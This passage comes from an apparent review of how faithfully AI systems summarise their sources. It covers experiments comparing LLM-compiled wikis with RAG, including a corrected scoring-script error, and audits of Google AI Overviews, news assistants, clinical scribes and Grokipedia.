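Checking ten claims per summary can still take less work, since most of the effort may go into reading the source. A pilot on a few dozen summaries can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

The analysis has to use the same grouping. Zhang and colleagues calculated the intervals for their judges' error rates by resampling whole summaries, which kept each summary's claims together. Hobbs and Hinson resampled individual claims. If several claims in their test came from the same document, their two-point interval is probably too narrow, and the leading checkers are even harder to tell apart.

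When losses are very rare, a sample with no errors limits how high the error rate could be but does not prove that it is zero. If people check n independent claims and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, finding no errors in 300 claims, each from a different summary, rules out an error rate much above 1%.

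## Experiments on corpora compiled into wikis

Several experiments published in 2026 compared RAG with wikis compiled from a corpus. Cochran's is the most thoroughly documented. A mistake in its scoring script at first gave the wiki a large advantage in citation support, but the advantage disappeared when Cochran corrected the script.

### Two systems and three predictions

The corpus contained 24 research papers, eight each on AI ethics and law, climate science, and precision medicine. Claude Opus 4.7 compiled them into a wiki of linked pages. To answer a question, an agent running the same model listed the pages, opened the ones it selected and wrote an answer, with a limit of 30 turns. The RAG system also used Claude Opus 4.7, but it searched the papers once, kept the five best passages and answered from those.

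Both systems answered 13 questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each pair of answers from 1 to 10 without being told which system wrote each answer. They graded groundedness (whether claims trace to source material), organisation, awareness of conflicting findings, and links between papers.

Cochran registered three predictions before grading began. The registered rules also required averaging the two judges' scores on any criterion where they differed by more than two points on at least one answer, which happened on all four criteria.

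| Prediction | Registered test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wiki is better at combining papers. | At least 2 points ahead on both links and organisation, over four questions | 6.6 points ahead on links, 1.6 on organisation | Weakly supported |
| RAG is at least as good at looking up single facts. | Not behind on groundedness, over three questions | 0.7 points ahead | Supported |
| The wiki costs more to build but less to query. | More tokens to build, fewer per question | 645 times as many to build, 21 times as many per question | Refuted |

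The second prediction is the most closely related to source fidelity, but the evidence for it is thin. RAG was 2 points ahead in GPT-5.4's scores, while the wiki was 0.7 points ahead in Gemini's. On one of the three questions, RAG scored 9 and the wiki 6 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, compared with 4 and 10 with Gemini. In a registered statistical check, the probability that RAG was at least as good was 0.66, well below the 0.95 threshold for strong confirmation.

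The evidence that the wiki cost more is much stronger. Building it took about 905 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for the RAG index. Most of the wiki's tokens were repeated readings of stored text, which providers bill at about a tenth of the normal rate, but it still cost roughly 100 times as much to build. Only cheaper answers could have recovered this cost, but answering each question took about 127,000 tokens with the wiki, compared with 6,000 with RAG.

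The wiki agent started answering 77 minutes before the registration was complete, which broke one of the registered rules. Cochran discloses this and points out that the questions and grading criteria had been fixed 43 hours earlier. By design, eight of the 13 questions were expected to favour the wiki, three to favour RAG and two to favour neither.

### Judges who disagreed about groundedness

A rank correlation of 1 means that two judges put the answers in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Across the 26 answers, the two judges' correlations were:

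| Criterion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Links between papers | 0.81 |
| Organisation | 0.65 |
| Awareness of conflicting findings | 0.41 |
| Groundedness | 0.04 |

The judges therefore barely agreed on which answers were well grounded. They also disagreed about which system did better overall. GPT-5.4 gave RAG an average of 7.00 for groundedness and the wiki 6.31, while Gemini gave RAG 8.15 and the wiki 9.69.

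Links between papers was the only criterion that involved counting, because it asked whether an answer combined at least two papers. Cochran suggests that concrete definitions make judges more consistent, but this is only a reasonable guess, since there were just four criteria and no test of different wordings. Either way, a single grade for groundedness from one of these judges would be a poor measure of source fidelity. The written comments may be more informative. GPT-5.4 mentioned in six of its 13 notes that the wiki's answers paraphrased or lost precision.

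The wiki's large lead on links also depended on the version of RAG it was compared with. In a follow-up, the model split each question into two to five smaller ones, ran the RAG search for each and wrote one answer from all the results. This reduced the wiki's lead from 6.6 points to 0.4 and used less than a third as many tokens as the wiki. Length may explain part of both results, because a longer answer has more room to connect papers. The answers averaged 385 words for ordinary RAG, 604 for the version with smaller questions and 740 for the wiki, the same order as their scores for links.

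### The truncated passages

For a finer measure, Cochran had Claude split the answers from the two main systems into 466 atomic claims. GPT-5.4 then compared each claim that had a citation with the passages it cited. Under its strict instructions, a claim with any detail not in the passages counted as only partly supported.

The first version of the paper reported that 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims were supported and 6.2% were unsupported, compared with 18.9% and 34.1% for RAG. It attributed the difference to compilation turning evidence into short statements that are easy to cite accurately.

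The script had cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters before GPT-5.4 judged the claims that cited it. The passages RAG cited were about 2,500 characters long and the excerpts from wiki pages about 430, so GPT-5.4 had incomplete evidence for 128 of RAG's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's 241.

Cochran then rescored the same claims on full passages, with the same model and prompt. Because a model's verdicts vary from run to run, a control run repeated the RAG scoring with the cut still in place:

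| Scoring of RAG's claims | Supported | Unsupported | Verdicts changed from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, cut passages | 18.9% | 34.1% | |
| Control run, cut passages | 22.7% | 36.4% | 19 of 132 |
| Corrected run, full passages | 53.8% | 12.1% | 57 of 132 |

The control run shows that little of the change was due to chance. Under the corrected scoring, 41.5% of the wiki's cited claims were supported, so RAG was now ahead. The wiki still had fewer unsupported claims (7.1%), and about half of its claims were partly supported. Cochran withdrew the original comparison and the explanation for it.

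The correction also changed the assessment of the RAG variant that splits questions. Its citations were the worst of the three systems, with only 32.4% of cited claims supported and 32.0% unsupported, even though it had nearly matched the wiki at connecting papers.

Repeating the scoring would not have exposed the mistake, because the same text would have been missing each time. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 86% to 90% of claims when it scored the same input twice. A similar cut remains uncorrected in the step that split the answers into claims, where the model was given only 600 characters of each source. The damage is probably limited because the model took its citations from the answers themselves.

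### What the 100 human labels established

Cochran had people check the scorer, which revealed the truncation. Two annotators independently labelled 100 cited claims, 50 from each system, against the full passages. They weren't told that the claims came from two systems. A rule fixed in advance required the scorer to agree with the annotators about whether a claim was supported on at least 70% of claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40.

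| Comparison | Claims agreed on, out of 100 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 94 | 0.81 |
| First scorer and each annotator | 54 and 50 | 0.23 and 0.19 |
| Corrected scorer and each annotator | 69 and 65 | 0.40 and 0.33 |

The corrected scorer narrowly missed the standard for agreement with one annotator and clearly missed it with the other. The annotators never settled their disagreements. If they had, the scorer would have agreed with the combined labels on 64 to 70 claims, so it might just have met the standard of 70.

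The first scorer labeled 14 RAG claims unsupported that both annotators considered supported. For 13 of these, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the 1,500th character. The other cause of disagreement was the scorer's strictness, which the correction did not change. In every remaining disagreement, the annotator accepted a claim that the scorer labeled partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted.

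Some of the scorer's mistakes were misreadings. In its first run, it flagged a hazard ratio of 1.38 in a RAG answer as contradicting the 1.37 in the cited table. The table gave both numbers, one for a narrower and one for a broader definition of a heart-related event, and the answer had reported both correctly.

The annotators judged that the sources cited by RAG supported 78% of its sampled claims. For the wiki, one annotator put the figure at 78% and the other at 86%. RAG had more unsupported claims, at 16% against 6% or 10% for the wiki, but neither difference was significant in a conventional test. With 50 claims per system, the 95% interval around a difference of zero extends about 16 points in each direction, so the sample could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The results give no good evidence that either system cites more accurately, nor do they establish that the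 two are equally accurate.

The annotators were also not completely blind, because passage length alone would be enough to identify the system behind 97% of the claims. They did not check how the answers were split into claims, or the judges' grades from 1 to 10.

### How to measure fidelity to the papers

These labels all come from comparing wiki answers with wiki pages, so they cannot show whether the pages are faithful to the papers. Cochran names a comparison with the original papers as the main follow-up.

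That test would cover all three links between paper, page and answer. For the two that start from the answer, people would label each claim twice, once against the cited page and once against the paper behind it. An invented result for 200 wiki claims might look like this:

| | Paper supports the claim | Paper does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page supports the claim | 136 | 24 | 160 |
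| Page does not support it | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Checking claims against the pages alone would give the wiki a score of 80%, but only 70% of its claims are faithful to the papers. The 24 claims in the top row accurately copy errors on the pages. The four in the second row might come from the model's own knowledge. RAG cites the papers directly, so its score would be comparable with the 70%, not the 80%.

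Measuring the remaining step, from paper to wiki page, requires checking whether the pages omit qualifiers and caveats that limit each paper's main results. This would find losses that none of the 13 questions covered.

In Cochran's comparison, the text, the search method and the amount of computation all changed together. A third system, in which the same agent browses the original papers with the same tools, could separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of browsing. The sample size would also have to account for the clustering of claims within papers. If claims from the same paper have a correlation of 0.2, 200 claims from 24 papers give about as much information as 80 independent claims, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

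### Compiling without knowing the questions

Huerta's WiCER experiment comes closer to measuring what compilation loses, because it grades answers against reference answers based on the original documents. It used 17 topics, each with 80 documents and 400 questions. The documents are invented, so a model cannot fill a gap in the wiki from memory. Claude Sonnet compiled each topic's documents into a wiki without seeing the questions. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered them with the whole wiki in its context window, and Claude Sonnet graded the answers from 1 to 5.

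| What the answering model read | Length compared with the originals | Average score | Answers with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original documents | 100% | 3.46 | 17.3% |
| Wiki with a target length of 75% | 35.4% | 2.32 | 52.9% |
| Wiki with a target length of 50% | 12.2% | 2.25 | 57.1% |
| Wiki with a target length of 25% | 8.2% | 2.14 | 60.3% |
| RAG | Five passages per question | 3.63 | 17.7% |

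The compiling model cut far more than instructed. When told to keep three quarters of the text, it kept about a third. Cuts beyond that point made little difference to the scores. The longest wikis were more than four times the length of the shortest but scored only 0.18 points higher.

The answer to every question was in a single document, which is about the hardest test for a summary. A reader who wanted only the gist of a topic would have noticed less of the loss. The answering model was also small and is now old, though a stronger one could not have recovered a fact from an invented document once the summary had lost it.

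WiCER tries to repair the wiki by testing it and compiling it again:

1. Compile the documents and answer one test question about each of the 80.
2. For every answer with the lowest score, find the facts in the original document that the wiki dropped.
3. Compile again, with an instruction to keep those facts.
4. Repeat until no answer gets the lowest score or the improvement becomes small.

After one or two rounds, the average score rose from 2.17 to 3.18, and the share of answers with the lowest score fell from 55.1% to 24.8%. As a control, Huerta had the compiling model keep random passages instead of the missing facts, and the average rose by only 0.16 points.

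These gains probably overstate how much the wiki improved. The 80 questions used for the final scores appear to be the same ones used to select the facts to keep. Adding the answers to the wiki and then asking the same questions should raise the score, and the control doesn't correct for this because random passages seldom contain the answers. Huerta also reports that keeping some facts pushed others out. The other 320 questions on each topic would have been a fairer test, since they could reveal new losses as well as repairs.

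In a separate test, the same small model did better with 30 insurance articles in its context window than with RAG, scoring 4.38 against 4.08. Human editors had prepared those articles, and no model had rewritten them. The result supports giving a model a short, well-edited collection to read, but it does not show that a model can compile one faithfully.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Two other comparisons favoured the wiki. Zhang (2026) compared a wiki with a keyword-based RAG system on 28 questions about university grant policies in China. According to Cochran's summary, citation recall was low for both, at 0.242 for the wiki and 0.095 for RAG. Zhang's wiki also needed much less text per question than RAG, the opposite of Cochran's result.

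Ming and colleagues tested their LLM-Wiki system on three public benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. These questions require several steps, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's date of birth. LLM-Wiki had the highest F1 score on all three, at 0.839, 0.739 and 0.911. The strongest alternative, LightRAG, scored 0.819, 0.659 and 0.847.

| Comparison | Texts | How the model reads the wiki | Result |
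|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 24 research papers | An agent opens pages | Wiki better at links; no established difference in citation support |
| Huerta (WiCER) | 80 invented documents per topic | The whole wiki at once | RAG clearly better before refinement |
| Zhang | University grant policies | The system retrieves selected pages | Wiki better on citation recall |
| Ming and colleagues | Passages from public benchmarks | An agent searches and opens pages | Wiki better on answers |

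Differences in how the model reads the wiki explain much of the disagreement over token use. An agent that opens one page after another uses tokens on every page and on its own reasoning between them, whereas a system that retrieves a few short pages can use fewer tokens than ordinary RAG. The comparison also depends on the version of RAG, as the test with smaller questions showed.

Wikis also do better when the model is already familiar with the texts. The model that Ming and colleagues used scored between 0.456 and 0.638 on their three benchmarks without any documents, so it already knew many of the answers. If compilation dropped a director's date of birth, the model could sometimes supply it from memory. WiCER used invented documents, so its model could not fill gaps this way, and its wikis did far worse. WiCER's results are more relevant to anyone compiling new or obscure papers.

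The results also depend on the kind of question. Links between pages help a model move from a film to its director, for example, and Ming and colleagues found larger gains on questions that needed more steps. None of the four comparisons tested whether claims kept their population, duration or interval, so a wiki could score highest on every benchmark in the table even if its page on drug A had lost the stroke caveat.

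RAPTOR and GraphRAG, compiled designs that build layers of summaries, scored lower than ordinary RAG with vector search on two of the three benchmarks. Ming and colleagues suggest that these summaries lose exact names and relations. Their own pages store facts, links and source references separately. This may preserve more than running prose does, but their main results do not isolate that effect.

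### Error logs and new facts

LLM-Wiki logs the errors it makes during construction in an "Error Book". After each batch of pages, code checks for structural faults such as broken links, and a model checks for unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. The system records the likely cause of each error, writes a rule from it, and adds the rule to the prompt for later batches. It rechecks the affected pages periodically and closes the entry once the error is gone.

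Links to pages that did not exist made up 29.1% to 63.8% of the logged errors, depending on the corpus, and badly formed references another 18.9% to 28.5%. Code can find every broken link, but finding an unsupported fact depends on a model's judgement, so these shares do not show that errors of content are rare. The faulty references also matter for fidelity, because a reader cannot check a page against a paper if the reference does not lead to it.

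One of the rules lets the compiling model add a detail about a person or thing only if the cited source digest supports it. A digest is itself a wiki page, so a page can satisfy this rule while repeating a mistake in the digest.

A wiki that follows the news has to select which new facts to keep before anyone asks about them. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) proposes predicting their importance. For company news, a model estimates whether unusually large share-price movements will follow an article. For Wikipedia, the signal is an unusually high rate of edits. The wiki keeps the facts with the highest scores and drops older ones when it runs out of room. Neither signal measures whether a fact limits another claim, so a caveat that doesn't affect the share price would be an early candidate for removal.

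Huerta measured regret, the total amount by which the wiki's answers scored below those from an ideal wiki compiled with knowledge of which news would later matter. On Wikipedia, regret was +16.0 over 119 questions, or 0.13 points per question. On company news, it was −20.0 over 173 questions, so the ordinary wiki scored higher than the ideal one.

That odd result is connected with the paper's main warning that model judges are unreliable on facts from after their training. A judge with no training data on a merger may mark a correct answer about it as an error. Huerta recommends relying on the difference between matched answers instead of their absolute scores. This helps if the judge is equally harsh on both, but the wiki with more new facts may lose more points, which would bias the difference too. A more direct solution for source fidelity is to give the judge the source passage and instructions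 to use nothing else, so that it needs no outside information about the merger.

### When a note keeps the answer but loses the working

A compiled page can preserve a conclusion but drop the evidence someone would need to correct it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, studied this with short notes that a model carries from one session to the next. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The experiment introduces a false subtotal of $27 for the pens, so the model reaches a total of $55 instead of $46. A note of limited length then carries over either the wrong total or the list of items. In the next session, the user says that the subtotal for the pens was wrong but doesn't give the right one.

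The model almost never recovered the right answer when its note gave only the total, but it usually did when the note listed the items. Padding the total-only notes with neutral text made no difference, so the list helped because of its content, not its length.

The paper's detailed result is narrower than its subtitle, *A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*. Four of the eight models confidently gave the old wrong total but declined to answer when the note was empty. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases, but when they had to fill in a form with no option to decline, they entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. They never did so with an empty note.

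Kwon proposes an instruction to keep the source and drop any conclusion that the reader can work out again. With a weak model writing the notes, this recovered 49% to 88% of the right answers, and with a frontier model it recovered all of them. It works only when the source is short enough to fit. If a long list gets cut off, the model may add up the remaining items and give another wrong total, unless the note records that the list is incomplete.

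Research findings rarely compress this neatly, and a wiki page's conclusions are more often too broad than plainly false. The same principle still applies to the drug A page. A reader who sees only "about 4 mmHg" cannot reassess the result. Writing "4.1 mmHg, 95% interval 0.6 to 7.6, 412 adults aged 65 or over" takes little more space and lets the reader judge the result's strength and scope.

### Whether links to the originals repair the loss

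One possible defense of compiled wikis is that the loss is harmless if every page links to its source. The best test of this comes from agents that learn from earlier tasks. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace, a memory system with three layers much like those of a compiled wiki. The bottom layer is a full record of each earlier attempt at a task. The middle layer is a model-written account of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and the top layer contains short lessons with links to both.

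The experimenters compared WikiTrace with a version that had the same lessons but no access to the records behind them. They used eight sets of tasks, such as household chores in a text-based world and customer service for a shop:

| Memory | Average score | Failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (on a rerun) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
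| Lessons with links to the records | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The links helped, but most of the gain came from the lessons alone. Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. A model judge traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed. In 70 cases the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but the agent applied it outside its proper conditions, as a reader does with a finding that has lost its qualifiers. These two causes accounted for 26 failures with lessons only and 13 with WikiTrace, so the links roughly halved this kind of error.

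In the text-based worlds, the agent followed a link to an earlier record or account in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, even though its prompt encouraged it to look. These runs had a larger advantage over lessons only than runs in which it opened nothing, but the agent chose when to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Runs in which it opened nothing also did better than lessons only, so reading the records cannot explain the whole improvement.

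Agents reading a research wiki would probably have less reason to check the source record than agents in a simulated kitchen, which find out at once that a cupboard won't open. The WikiTrace prompt tells the agent to open the record when a lesson lacks necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson, comes from a failed attempt, or leads to an action that fails. The claim "Drug A lowers blood pressure in adults by about 4 mmHg" meets none of these conditions. It looks complete, it may come from the only page on the subject, and nothing visibly fails when the model tells a 40-year-old that the drug would work.

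Kwon also found that access to the source was not enough. Having a memory system search the source, rather than changing what its notes kept, did not restore the model's ability to correct itself.

Links make a loss reversible in Colaco and Lahjouji's sense, since the system can go back for what it dropped. A designer could use this by requiring the agent to open the paper whenever an answer gives a number or applies a finding to a particular group of people. For the 40-year-old, the agent would find the age limit by reading one extra passage. The extra reading would add to the tokens used per question, and in Cochran's comparison the wiki already used 21 times as many tokens as RAG.

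## Audits of AI summaries in use

In most experiments on source fidelity, researchers choose the texts and write the prompts. An audit instead examines what a finished product gives its users. It covers choices that tests of the model alone leave out, such as how the software searches, which template it fills in and whether it answers at all. But the auditor does not control the source, so the cause of an error is harder to find.

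### Support for claims in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the short answers, with links, that Google shows above its search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them using pages that the search system retrieves, so they are a form of RAG. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. Google showed one for 65% of the searches phrased as questions and for 10% of the rest.

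Another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims. It then compared each claim with the text of every page that the Overview cited, and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
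| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |

The last three labels together cover 11.0% of claims, which is the headline rate. "Omitted" means that the claim is missing from the sources, so the label marks an unsupported addition, not something the summary left out. In one "incorrect" claim, an Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while the cited page described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

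A stricter reader would also reject some of the "vague" claims. One Overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., but the page that gave this time was about the 2025 ceremony. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

Other measurement problems make the rate too high. The researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, and 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from Overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote an Overview and when the researchers saved the cited page, which is largely why fewer than half of the claims in the climate category passed.

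Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. Grok was too lenient in the other two. The flagged claims therefore probably lack support in the text Grok saw, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how many errors Grok labeled clear. Grok gave most claims that label, and one mistake among 20 clear verdicts is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 25%. Correcting some of those mistakes would only change the label from clear to vague.

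In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from the same product in September 2026. They submitted 3,610 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations compiled by OpenAI, and received an Overview for 96% of them. HallOumi, a model trained to check claims against documents, compared 12,175 statements with the pages Google had cited for them and found support for only 47.1%. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages advised this.

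HallOumi was stricter than human coders, accepting 54% of the 100 statements they labelled, while they accepted 67%. Correcting for its errors raised the estimate for the full set to 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 human labels.

The gap between the two audits is larger still on health alone, because 94.8% of the health claims in the trending searches had support. Those claims came from only 74 Overviews, but the methods also differed in ways that matter:

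- Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the Overview, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages cited for that statement.
- The trending-search audit divided an average Overview into 13 claims and the health audit into about seven statements. A longer statement has more details that can fail.
- The checkers were different models, and HallOumi was known to be strict.

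Question length probably explains little of the gap. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, but restricting the analysis to shorter ones did not change the main conclusions. Neither team applied the other's method to its own Overviews, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes to the gap.

### Journalists' grades for news assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest audit of news answers discussed here. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact. The EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*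 (2026), but the audit tested 2025 versions of the assistants.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as crediting a claim to an outlet that had not made it, and about 20% had major accuracy problems. The total rises to 81% when minor faults are included, according to the security association ASIS International.

Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, gives the rates of significant issues as 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Gemini is an outlier, and without it the average would be about 34%. Most of its excess came from sourcing, where 72% of its answers had a significant problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. On questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this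 one.

These rates measure the quality of news answers, which is broader than source fidelity. An answer could repeat its source exactly and still fail for lack of context. The judges also had a stake in the outcome, since the EBU (2025) and its members are pressing regulators to enforce the law on information integrity. That is no reason to dismiss their grades, but it would be useful for people outside the news industry to repeat the audit.

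### How strictness changed the census of clinical scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were American encounters from a public dataset, and the team wrote the other 40. The scribes were the versions on sale, but none of the 565 notes came from live care.

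The count had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, usually for one known kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. It passed on the 5,898 that it considered important.
3. Two models from different developers tried to refute each one, and a third model settled any disagreement.

The process left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Access to a patient record might have prevented some invented names and dates, but none of the products had it. Without those two kinds of error, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

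Some of the errors were invented facts. Two products described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, and one named a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Other errors made the doctor's statements sound more certain. In one case, an ECG that the patient still had to arrange was recorded as performed that day.

One of the three AI scribes repeatedly left out the working diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. This omission accounted for 53 findings across both of that scribe's note templates, and the other two scribes had no findings of this kind. The fault probably comes from the scribe's note format, so a test of the underlying model alone could easily have missed it.

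The reported failure rate depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 of the possible errors again under a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share it verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Across all the standards they tried, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

Clinicians' judgements suggest that the published rate is somewhat low. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also accepted all 13 rejected findings mixed in with these, all of which the models had rated important. The test cannot show whether the strict standard had excluded real errors or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

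The strict standard may also have excluded omissions in particular. Omissions made up 23.1% of the census findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues acknowledge in their omission benchmark that the census probably undercounts them.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so the census rate doesn't measure how much harm scribes add. In one scribe company's evaluation, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters.

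### Grokipedia, with Wikipedia as the standard

Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia from xAI, which has not disclosed how it produces the articles. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) compared it with their own system of the same name, in which GPT-5 mini writes articles without looking anything up. They chose the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also had a Grokipedia version.

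GPT-4.1 nano extracted up to ten claims from each article and labelled them supported, refuted or impossible to verify. It checked them against the matching Wikipedia article and, separately, against pages from 133 selected websites. LLMpedia scored higher on factuality than Grokipedia, although its wording was about half as similar to Wikipedia's as Grokipedia's was.

Saeed and Razniewski designed both the test and one of the two competitors, which is a reason for caution. They have released their prompts, articles and verdicts, so others can check the result. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the model's verdicts based on Wikipedia. The model had labelled 33 of the claims refuted and the annotator only 24, so the model's count of outright errors may be too high.

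The comparison also can't show whether Grokipedia is more or less accurate than Wikipedia. Wikipedia was the standard, so a true detail that only Grokipedia included would count as unverifiable. The comparison doesn't measure source fidelity either. That would require comparing Grokipedia's articles with the texts its model worked from, which xAI has not identified.

### Claims, answers and documents

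An audit can report the share of claims that fail or the share of answers that contain a failure. The second figure is usually much higher, because one bad claim is enough. If each claim fails independently with probability p, the chance that a document with m claims contains at least one failure is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If unsupported claims occurred independently, a rate of 11% and an average of 13 claims per AI Overview would mean that 78% of Overviews contained at least one. The actual figure was 58%, largely because unsupported claims tended to occur together in the same Overviews. Under the same assumption, a wiki page with 50 claims and an error rate of 1% would contain an error about 40% of the time, so counting flawed documents makes long pages look worse than short answers of the same quality.

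The total also depends on which statements count at all. Google attached no source to about a fifth of the statements in the health Overviews, although they stated facts. The usual support rate leaves these out. Counting them as failures gives a very different figure:

| Audit | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims that the cited pages do not support | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Overviews with at least one such claim | 58.1% |
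| Xu and colleagues | Overviews in which more than half of the claims lack support | 2.7% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements that their pages do not support, after correction | 43.3% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Factual statements with no support or no citation, after correction | 59.8% |

Unverifiable claims have a similar effect. In a much larger set of articles by GPT-5 mini, Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and did not settle the rest. Counting only the settled claims would give an accuracy of about 98%.

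The 618 findings in the scribe census correspond to roughly 265 distinct errors, because several searches could report the same error. The share of notes with a failure avoids this double counting but depends on the mix of products. The scribe with the lowest rate wrote half of the notes because it produced two for each consultation. Giving the three products equal weight would raise the overall rate from 31.3% to about 35%.

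### Errors from searching, from sources and from rewriting

Suppose an Overview falsely states that drug A prevents strokes and cites a health website. The search may have returned a page about a different drug, the website may itself make the false claim, or the website may report only that drug A lowers blood pressure and the model may have overstated the result. Only the third is an error in rewriting the source. A support check, which tests whether the cited page supports the claim, would pass the second case and fail the other two without showing which had occurred.

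Auditors outside the company see the answer and its links, but not the passages that the software gave the model, so they may not be able to tell why an answer is wrong. In the EBU audit, for example, an assistant told testers from Radio France in May 2025 that the Pope was Francis, who had died the month before. The model may have relied on its training or faithfully summarised an old article.

The health audit raises a more basic doubt about whether Overviews depend on the cited pages at all. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against criteria written by physicians. An Overview's combined score for accuracy and completeness was almost unrelated to how well the cited pages supported it (rank correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% of the available points versus 39.2%).

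Gemini may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or it may write the answer before finding pages to cite. The pages may also be out of date. Agnoli and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and suggest comparing Gemini's answers with and without search. If Gemini did write from memory, many of the unsupported statements did not come from rewriting a source.

Omissions are common by the physicians' criteria, under which the Overviews earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness. But the criteria describe what a good answer should contain, whether or not the cited pages included it, so the score cannot measure how much Gemini left out from its sources.

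Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the sites supported the claims, so citing more credible sites alone would not solve the problem of unsupported claims.

Scribes are easier to audit because each note has one known source, the consultation. But two of the three products worked from audio, which adds a step where errors can enter. One of them replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The error may have occurred during speech recognition or when the model wrote the note. The product that received written transcripts had the lowest error rate, but the products differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the transcripts.

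A company could separate these causes by saving the passages its model received. Checkers could then test whether the passages were reliable and relevant to the question, and whether the answer followed from them.

### Whether readers check the sources

Errors in a summary matter more when readers don't open the original, and most seem not to. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they click, and those who do click may not check the claim.

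Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. The experiment did not measure how often people checked statements in the Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues, citing a 2025 Pew Research Center study, say that users rarely check them.

Doctors have a stronger reason to check, because they sign the notes that a scribe drafts. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so they did not share the models' weakness with omissions. The census did not test how many of its 618 findings a signing doctor would have noticed.

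None of these audits covers the AI tools that scholarly platforms such as Semantic Scholar and JSTOR now offer for asking questions about papers. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers use a tool of this kind. Their interface splits both the model's answer and the source papers into claims, then matches them. As the researcher reads, it marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support and shows claims from the papers that the answer left out.

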